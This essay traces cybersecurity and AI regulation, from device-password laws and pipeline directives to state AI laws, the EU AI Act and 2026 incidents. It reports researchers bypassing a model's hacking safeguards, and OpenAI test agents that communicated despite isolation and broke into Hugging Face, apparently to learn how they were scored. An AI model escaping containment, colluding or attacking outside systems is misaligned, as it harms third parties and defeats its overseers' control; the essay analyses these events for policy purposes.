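Britain made part of the code binding on April 29, 2024. Manufacturers may no longer use universal default passwords, and they must publish a way to report flaws and state how long a product will receive security updates. They don't have to provide updates for any minimum period. The largest fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

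This is one of the better examples of the sequence Anthropic proposed for AI, in which voluntary policies serve as a prototype for law. The code gave companies more than five years to prepare, and the government made only a few of its provisions compulsory. But it is hard to show that the code made the law milder. California's law on connected devices, passed in September 2018 before Britain had published the final code, was also mild. It required "reasonable" security features and offered unique passwords as one way to comply. Perhaps legislators in both places chose modest rules because the attack had caused inconvenience rather than injuries.

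The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which entered into force in December 2024, is much broader, covering most products with software or a network connection. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products, and provide more detail within 72 hours. The same deadlines apply to severe security incidents. Requirements on secure design and updates take effect in December 2027, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide revenue.

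The EU therefore imposed a reporting duty before its more demanding standards. Regulators could use the reports from the first fifteen months to see which flaws matter most, although the act already sets out the main design requirements. A reporting rule can cost companies little and still create new security risks. In 2023, while legislators were debating the act, dozens of security experts warned that governments would accumulate a list of unfixed flaws that spies or criminals might steal.

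### The pipeline directives

In 2000, the Senate committee on the Y2K bug predicted that protecting critical infrastructure would be the next major challenge. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) was responsible for securing American pipelines but relied on voluntary guidelines. At one point in 2014, its pipeline branch had a staff of one.

On May 7, 2021, criminals locked computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45% of the fuel used on the East Coast, and demanded a ransom. The company shut the pipeline for five days. Drivers rushed to buy gasoline, and thousands of stations ran out. The attackers had used a remote-access account that needed only a password. Colonial's chief executive told senators that the password was complicated, but a second check, such as a code sent to a phone, would have done more to stop them. Colonial had also put off a voluntary TSA review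 of its security, citing the pandemic and an office move.

TSA issued its first, fairly light directive less than three weeks after the attack. It required operators of critical pipelines to report incidents within 12 hours, name a security coordinator and review their own weaknesses. A second directive in July listed specific technical measures and deadlines, and TSA initially kept the text from the public. Operators complained that many of the measures suited office computers better than the machines that control pumps and valves, because updating those machines may mean stopping the flow of fuel.

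TSA rewrote the July directive a year later. Operators now had to meet specific goals, such as keeping an intruder in the office network from reaching the pipeline controls, but could propose how to meet them in a plan for TSA to approve. TSA corrected its rules much faster than Congress corrected Sarbanes-Oxley. The directives expired after a year unless TSA renewed them, so officials had to review them, which helped improve the rules. But TSA kept renewing them, issued similar ones to railroads in December 2021, and in November 2024 proposed making the pipeline requirements permanent.

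TSA could act so fast because a law Congress passed after the September 11 attacks let it issue urgent security directives without public comment. This fits Higgs's account of how officials use powers gained in one emergency during the next.

Large power companies faced much the same danger from hackers as pipeline companies did, but had been subject to binding cybersecurity standards since 2008. Industry experts helped write those standards, and companies had time to prepare for them. After the attack on Colonial, the power companies received no comparable set of emergency directives. This is some of the best evidence so far that an existing rule can spare an industry an emergency measure. But the attack hit a pipeline rather than the grid, and TSA had no authority over power companies, so they might have avoided such directives even without the standards. The standards were also partly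 a product of an earlier crisis, since Congress had authorized them two years after the 2003 blackout.

### How coercive the internet measures were

The scores below run from 1 (mild) to 3 (severe), as in the tables for biosafety and finance.

| Episode | Bindingness | Breadth | Penalties | Notice | Official discretion | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency response team, 1988 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
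| Encryption export limits, 1990s | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Year-2000 disclosure law, 1998 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Password guidance, 2004 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| British device code, 2018 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Pipeline directives, 2021 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Revised pipeline directive, 2022 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| British device law, 2024 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, 2024 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

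The 2021 pipeline directives and the export limits both gave officials wide discretion, but only the directives followed a crisis. Officials justified both on national security grounds, and that justification may matter more than timing. Some of the mildest measures also came after crises, since the response team followed an attack and the device code followed Mirai.

### The California Report's use of this history

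After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on regulating frontier AI. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), uses the history of the internet to argue that early choices matter.

Bommasani and colleagues begin with the engineers who designed the first networks for a small community of people who trusted each other. Researchers were already warning about poor security in 1976, when a journal article documented 339 computer-related crimes. Officials still dealt with incidents one at a time, and the Morris worm led to a prosecution rather than a redesign. Once businesses and the public depended on the internet, too many parties were involved to change it easily, and the flaws "had effectively become locked in". Bommasani and colleagues conclude that policymakers should build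 safety into AI while they still can.

The general point is sound and close to Collingridge's idea of entrenchment, but the worm is a poor example of it. Morris's program got in mainly through flaws in particular software and easily guessed passwords, which administrators could fix within days. Email would have been a better example, because its original design let anyone send a message under someone else's name, and engineers have spent decades adding partial remedies.

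The estimate of losses from the missed opportunity is also hard to use. Bommasani and colleagues put the damage at "millions of dollars annually", but in the next sentence they put consumers' losses at 0.9–4.1% of GDP. For the United States in 2025, that would be roughly $270 billion to $1.2 trillion a year. Neither figure shows how much a safer early design would have saved, since many crimes rely on tricking people or on software flaws that would have existed on any network.

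The argument also assumes that officials would have made good choices if they had acted early. Two of the American government's most important early choices about networks were mistakes. One was the limit on exporting encryption, which the report's section on the internet does not discuss. The other was a rule requiring federal agencies, from 1990, to buy equipment that used OSI, a set of international networking standards. Buyers chose the internet's own standards instead, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995. The rule did little lasting harm because it applied only to government purchases and few products came to depend on it.

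Even widespread flaws can be fixed later if a few organizations control the important parts of a system. Most web traffic was once unencrypted. Although no law required the change, browser makers began to mark unencrypted sites as insecure, and a nonprofit gave away the certificates that sites needed. The share of pages that Chrome users loaded over encrypted connections rose from roughly half in 2015 to more than nine in ten by 2020.

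Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that AI differs from the internet because developers can test models in isolation and have more control over how people use them. These differences make lock-in less likely, at least for models that stay on their developers' servers. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend milder measures than the history they recount might suggest. They favor disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and harm reporting, and advise officials to keep technical thresholds easy to revise. The encryption episode strongly supports that last recommendation. But a lack of disclosure hurt the early internet less than the absence of anyone with both the authority and the incentive to act on warnings that researchers had already published.

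## AI safeguards adopted before the incidents of 2026

Before the emergencies of mid-2026, AI safeguards ranged from company promises with no penalties for breaking them to a European law with heavy fines. The record of these safeguards shows how well companies keep promises that become expensive and how readily legislators correct early rules.

### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. These included letting outsiders test their models for dangerous abilities and protecting the models' weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House set no penalties and created no way to check whether the companies kept their commitments.

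In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the 16 companies' public documents up to the end of 2024 for evidence on each. Two researchers scored every company separately, agreed 76% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI met 25 and Apple met four. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

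Four indicators on labels for AI-made sound and images inflate these scores, because companies that made no such models got full marks on them. Without those four, the average falls to about 47%. The scores may also understate some companies' safeguards, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, and companies have good reason not to describe their defenses against theft.

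The study can't show how the companies would have behaved if they had promised nothing. The first seven signers scored 69% on average and the next eight 45%, although both groups had more than fifteen months to carry out their commitments. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were already closer to the commitments. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share private information with the government. Self-interest doesn't fully explain the scores, though, because half the companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, a practice that is useful to a company.

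At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, later joined by four more, promised to publish safety frameworks defining which risks they considered intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, counted twelve companies with such frameworks by March 2026. By that count, at least eight of the twenty signers had not published one as promised.

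### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first such framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put the required protections in place before a model reached the next capability threshold. Anthropic dropped the promise to pause on February 24, 2026. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

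The first version of Anthropic's promise let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version also allowed this when any rival was about to reach one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections.

Anthropic kept its existing protections, including those against using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. It dropped its promises of more expensive protections that it would need later. For instance, security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing its models' weights became a recommendation for the whole industry. In return, Anthropic promised to report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months and published a list of safety goals that it said were not binding.

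Han and colleagues' model of a race predicts this kind of retreat when the prize is close. But Anthropic also had a reason unrelated to its rivals. Under the old policy, acknowledging that a model had reached a new threshold could force the company to pause, which gave it an incentive not to do so. A law with the same kind of threshold would create the same incentive unless someone other than the developer did the measuring.

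Williams and Freund at first disliked the change, then decided that it was better for Anthropic to be honest than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't keep. They still worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding the new reports. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some critics concluded that AI companies' safety commitments are worthless. That goes too far, since the surviving protections took a great deal of work to build. But a promise of expensive future restraint seems to be worth little while competitors are free to ignore it.

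### Three state laws and the bill that failed

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, be able to shut their models down, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it could give people a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

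California Governor Gavin Newsom signed *SB 53* in September 2025. The law requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. They must also publish a report when they release a new model, tell the state about serious safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Each company decides how much risk is acceptable and may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law had been in force for eight weeks when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and it did nothing to prevent this.

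New York's RAISE Act became milder before it took effect. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it to bring it close to California's law. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

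Illinois then went further than either state. Its SB 315 uses nearly the same definitions and duties, but also requires large developers to pay an independent auditor to check their compliance each year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first state law to require this. Governor Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, but the House had already passed it 110–0 on May 27, according to the website anintent, which cites NBC News, so it wasn't a reaction to the events of that summer.

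| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | California | California | New York | Illinois |
| In force from | – | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting most incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
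| Largest fine, first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Largest fine, later violations | 30% of that cost | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

If the computing for a model cost $500 million, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of $50 million for a first violation that caused serious harm. SB 53 limits fines to $1 million per violation. The companies with the heaviest duties under SB 53 all have annual revenue above $500 million, so the largest fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any of them.

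Illinois revived the audits from SB 1047 less than two years after the veto, which gives some support to the fear that small rules grow. But New York scaled back its law over the same period, and none of the three states has revived the most coercive part of SB 1047, the ban on release. Some companies also want the laws to spread. OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. That could mean that the laws are easy to comply with, or that a large company would rather follow one set of rules than fifty.

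### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems by intended use. It banned a few uses and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. It had no obvious place for a model that can write poetry, screen applicants and help with a cyberattack. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament therefore added a separate chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025).

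A law based on the 2021 draft would have missed what soon became the most important kind of AI, which supports the case for waiting. The slow European procedure helped, because legislators could rewrite a draft much more easily than amend a finished law. The act entered into force in August 2024.

Companies were supposed to comply with the high-risk rules by following detailed technical standards, which the Commission requested from two European standards bodies in May 2023. The standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the rules, which were due to apply in August 2026. Parliament and the Council agreed in June 2026, and the EU published the amending law on July 24, nine days before the rules were due to apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says that the missing standards and slow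 national preparations had made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected". Rules for stand-alone systems now start in December 2027, sixteen months late, and rules for AI built into products such as machines start in August 2028, a year late.

The Commission had wanted the rules to apply six or twelve months after it confirmed that the standards were ready. Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Fixed dates make it easier for companies to plan, but they may arrive before the standards are ready. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one standard.

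The same amending law made some rules stricter. From December 2, 2026, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. But it also weakened the duty to ensure that staff understand AI, requiring only support for their learning. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the high-risk rules demand too much and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". On that view, legislators delayed the rules without correcting their excessive demands.

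The rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them, also on schedule, on August 2, 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). On August 24, its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October it was also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations, though Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes doubts about whether the act covers models that escape during testing.

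The EU has few people to use these powers. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff. National governments, which will enforce many of the high-risk rules, are behind schedule. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which authority would be its contact, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

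### Thresholds set in computing power

The EU and California both used the amount of computation used to train a model, counted in operations such as a single addition or multiplication, to apply these rules to the most capable models without burdening everyone else. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer must then test the model for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's law covers models above $10^{26}$, as Biden's 2023 executive order did.

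A developer can estimate this number before training begins. For a typical language model it is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion weights and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That makes about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which is above the European threshold and below California's.

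Danger would be a better criterion than computation, but it is much harder to measure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends computation thresholds because they are objective and allow officials to act early. They also spare small companies, which can't afford so much computing. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends them only as a first filter to find models that need a closer look.

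Compute thresholds become a worse filter as training methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained three years earlier with $10^{25}$ operations by using about $4 \times 10^{23}$, far below either threshold.

A developer can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each one, which is called inference scaling. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of a model trained with $10^{24}$ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. With 10,000 times as much computation per answer, it might perform like a model trained with $10^{27}$ operations. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the European, American and British approaches and found that none imposed duties based on computation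 during use.

Using this loophole means paying for the extra computation every time. If an ordinary answer costs a tenth of a cent, one with 10,000 times the computation costs $10. That is too much for a free chatbot, but trivial for a criminal group planning a major cyberattack. One possible fix is a lower threshold for models trained to benefit from longer computation.

The European threshold can also cover too many models. Companies now use so much computing power that, in April 2026, experts expected tens of models to pass it within months (Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Many of them will be well behind the frontier. The act partly addresses both this problem and the risk of missing dangerous smaller models, because a developer can argue that its model is not dangerous and the Commission can designate a smaller model that is. But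 each of those decisions takes time from the same small staff.

The encryption limits of the 1990s failed for a similar reason, so the power to update such numbers matters. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and it can do so without a new law. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for that year. But Bertuzzi reported in April that the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and national governments had asked for one. In September, Ansari still listed the threshold as $10^{25}$.

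California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definition, but only the legislature can change it. SB 1047, though stricter, would have been easier to correct in this respect because it let a state agency set the threshold. The $10^{26}$ threshold is still in use, although the executive order that introduced it is no longer in force. It spread to New York and Illinois as legislators copied each other's definitions, much as companies copied the NIST password advice. If it turns out to be wrong, all three legislatures will have to amend their laws.

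### Which safeguards held

The table uses the same rough scale as the earlier ones, from 1 (mild) to 3 (severe).

| Safeguard | Bindingness | Breadth | Penalties | Notice | Official discretion | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
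| EU rules for general-purpose models, 2024 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| EU rules for high-risk systems, 2024 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| SB 53, 2025 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| SB 315, 2026 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Competition weakened the law as well as company promises. The Commission wanted to reduce regulatory burdens to make European companies more competitive, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), and the delay to the high-risk rules was part of that effort. But the EU needed seven months, a public proposal and votes in two institutions to delay those rules, whereas Anthropic could drop its promise by publishing a new document.

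Seven months is fast compared with the ten years the EU will have taken to correct its law on genetically modified organisms. One reason may be that the high-risk rules had not yet taken effect. Few companies had finished paying to comply, so few had an interest in keeping the rules as they were. Legislators also faced a deadline, and doing nothing by then would have caused obvious problems.

The European compute threshold had no such deadline, and it stayed the same even though it would have been much easier to change. The pipeline directives of 2021 also improved when they were about to expire. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that a deadline does more to prevent lock-in than a power to amend that officials may not use.

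## Government responses to AI dangers in 2026

Two events in the summer of 2026 provide a first direct test of these arguments on AI. In June, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models because of a danger that had not yet hurt anyone. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers, and more than four months later Congress had not passed a law in response. The harsher response came in the case where no one had been hurt, which is the opposite of what we would expect if disasters were what made governments coercive.

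### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

President Trump's executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed officials to design a voluntary testing scheme. Developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models the scheme covered, using classified tests of hacking ability. Officials had 60 days to set up the scheme, so it was probably still being designed when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9.

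Fable and Mythos used the same underlying model. Fable was for the public and had safeguards that blocked most hacking tasks, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organizations. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, notes that American and British officials had reviewed Fable before its release.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed the finding to the Treasury secretary. Officials called Anthropic on Friday, June 12. According to a source close to the company, cited in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the officials gave no details and asked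 Anthropic to take Fable down within 90 minutes.

At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, quotes its main terms. "Until further notice", Anthropic needed a license to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. The Commerce Department did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did four days later.

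The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a company privately that it needs a license to export something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that officials had often used such notices to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but that this one was unprecedented in its breadth.

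It was also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user gets answers but never receives the model itself, and that the Commerce Department had treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. One regulation that Lutnick cited concerned military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, whereas the order covered all foreigners. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) finds the legal basis plausible, but notes that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, challenged the order in court on June 23.

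Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the danger was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find. The source close to the company also denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything.

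Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported later tests in which several weaker models found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to show how to exploit one of the flaws, which every model Anthropic tested could also do. If so, attackers could still get the same help from other models after Fable was withdrawn. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing center, had examined the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. At a House hearing in July, the department's export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, said that the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risks and named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments, according to S&P Global (2026).

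The government let some American organizations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. The company promised to give officials earlier access to important new models, tell them quickly about serious bypasses, supply staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard. It presented these commitments as its own, but it had negotiated with officials while they controlled access to its best products. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

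The table scores the order on the scale used for the other fields, from 1 (mild) to 3 (severe).

| Component | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bindingness | 3 | Anthropic could not lawfully refuse |
| Breadth | 2 | It covered two models from one company, but cut off all their users |
| Penalties | 3 | Lutnick threatened criminal as well as civil penalties |
| Notice | 3 | It took effect at once |
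| Official discretion | 3 | Officials published no standard and would judge each license application separately |
| Duration | 1 | It lasted 18 days, although the letter set no end date |

The order looks much like the American ban on short selling in 2008, which also came without warning and ended within three weeks. But the ban followed the failure of Lehman Brothers, while the order followed a laboratory finding, and nobody had reported an attack that used the bypass. So governments can impose emergency measures because of a danger they only suspect, and a safeguard that prevents disasters won't necessarily prevent those measures.

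### A missing procedure or a political quarrel

Many commentators blame the order's bluntness on the lack of a law. LawAI, a legal research group, argues that even if the order was justified, surprised officials had to improvise with powers not designed for AI, and Anthropic got no due process. Rasser thinks a proper procedure would have given officials milder options, such as requiring a patch or limiting who could use the model. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticizes the administration for using "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had" instead of its own new voluntary framework.

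The lack of a law doesn't fully explain how officials acted, though. They could have limited the order to the countries in the regulation they cited, which would have been easier to defend in court, and they could have given Anthropic a week to respond. Kessler told the House hearing that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary path. His remark suggests that some officials valued the leverage that unclear rules gave them.

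The other explanation for the June order is that the administration disliked Anthropic. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes a quarrel that began months earlier. Anthropic wanted to stop the Pentagon from using its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and in March the Pentagon named it a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Even Ball, who had worked for the administration, couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery".

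Some evidence suggests that the administration was not mainly trying to hurt Anthropic. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. The complaint about Anthropic came from one of its investors, and the administration lifted the controls after 18 days when it could have kept them in place for longer.

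Anthropic's own warnings may have contributed too. The company had said an earlier version of Mythos was too dangerous for general release. Kahn quotes a security researcher, Peter Girnus, who thought a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. In the 1970s, molecular biologists' public warning about gene splicing similarly encouraged legislators to propose laws.

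Both explanations are probably partly right. The quarrel may be why Anthropic got an order when OpenAI got a request, and the lack of a law meant that officials did not have to show their evidence to anyone first. If officials lacked a suitable procedure, a new law that gave them one would help. But if they wanted to punish a company, they could ignore the new procedure and use export controls again unless the law prevented it.

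The episode is evidence against the idea that voluntary safeguards spare a company coercion. Anthropic had applied its strongest safeguards yet to Fable and had let the government test them, but still got only hours of warning. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* quotes two opponents of AI regulation who also disliked the result, Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer. They expected companies to delay new models if officials kept using export controls without explanation.

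### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 16, Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). The agents were running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model during an internal test for which OpenAI had lowered some safeguards. In August, the independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

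Existing government measures did little about this kind of danger. Controls on who may use a released model do not apply to a model that its developer is still testing. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* concludes that the break-in probably fell below the reporting thresholds in the California, New York and Illinois transparency laws, of which only California's was in force. Even above those thresholds, companies have to report little more than a summary. The public therefore had to rely mostly on what the two companies chose to disclose.

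Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, warned that the incident could lead to the wrong rules. OpenAI described its models as so capable that they had escaped, which frightened people but also advertised the models. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) argues that this description makes a "kill switch" for runaway machines look like the obvious remedy, when the actual problem was that a company had reduced its safeguards and built a leaky test environment. She prefers incident reporting, independent audits of how companies contain their models, security standards for internal tests and liability for harm to others. She also expects a bad rule to last, and gives the example of website cookie notices, which are hard to get rid of even though people know they do little good.

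Her diagnosis fits what was known in July, but METR later found that hundreds of agents had cooperated in ways their developer had not approved, so the models' behavior was a problem as well as the poorly secured environment. Being able to shut agents down quickly would help in such a case, but someone would first have to notice the attack. Here, the victim announced it before OpenAI admitted any part in it.

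Others doubted that new rules would help. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said existing laws on computer crime were probably enough (Bolt, 2026, *Even After an AI Cyberattack*). Schneier (2026) argues in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that attempts to control such models are futile, because rules would have to be global and AI companies have enough money to weaken even national ones. He would concentrate on defending computer systems instead. In November, legal scholars were still debating how government should respond, and Harvard Law School made the break-in the subject of its Rappaport Forum (Harvard Law Today, 2026, *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?*).

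### The slow response in Congress

On July 22, within a day of OpenAI's admission, two members of Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, responded with the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and be able to shut down their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day.

The FRONTIER Act followed on July 23. Its main requirements were outside audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is time-stamped the morning of July 22, less than a day after OpenAI's admission, so its sponsors must have written most of it before the admission. Kingdon's theory of focusing events would predict this.

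By early December, Congress had not enacted any of the main bills on frontier AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees had approved eleven AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached a vote of the full House. In a letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups argued that the government needed to write mandatory standards in response to the summer's incidents.

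This is evidence against the claim that crises bring coercion. It resembles the aftermath of the Morris worm in 1988, when Congress also passed no law on network security. Neither incident injured anyone. Hugging Face's chief executive wasn't asking for new rules, so there was no angry victim to lead a campaign. More than four months is also a short time for Congress, which took 22 months to pass Dodd-Frank after Lehman Brothers failed.

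The bills became much stricter over those months. In early June, before either event, a bipartisan draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that the first version of the FRONTIER Act was also meant to set uniform national rules and avoid a patchwork of state ones.

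By December, three stricter bills were under discussion: a revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 in a press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. MONITOR is the strictest, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and FRONTIER leaves the most undecided.

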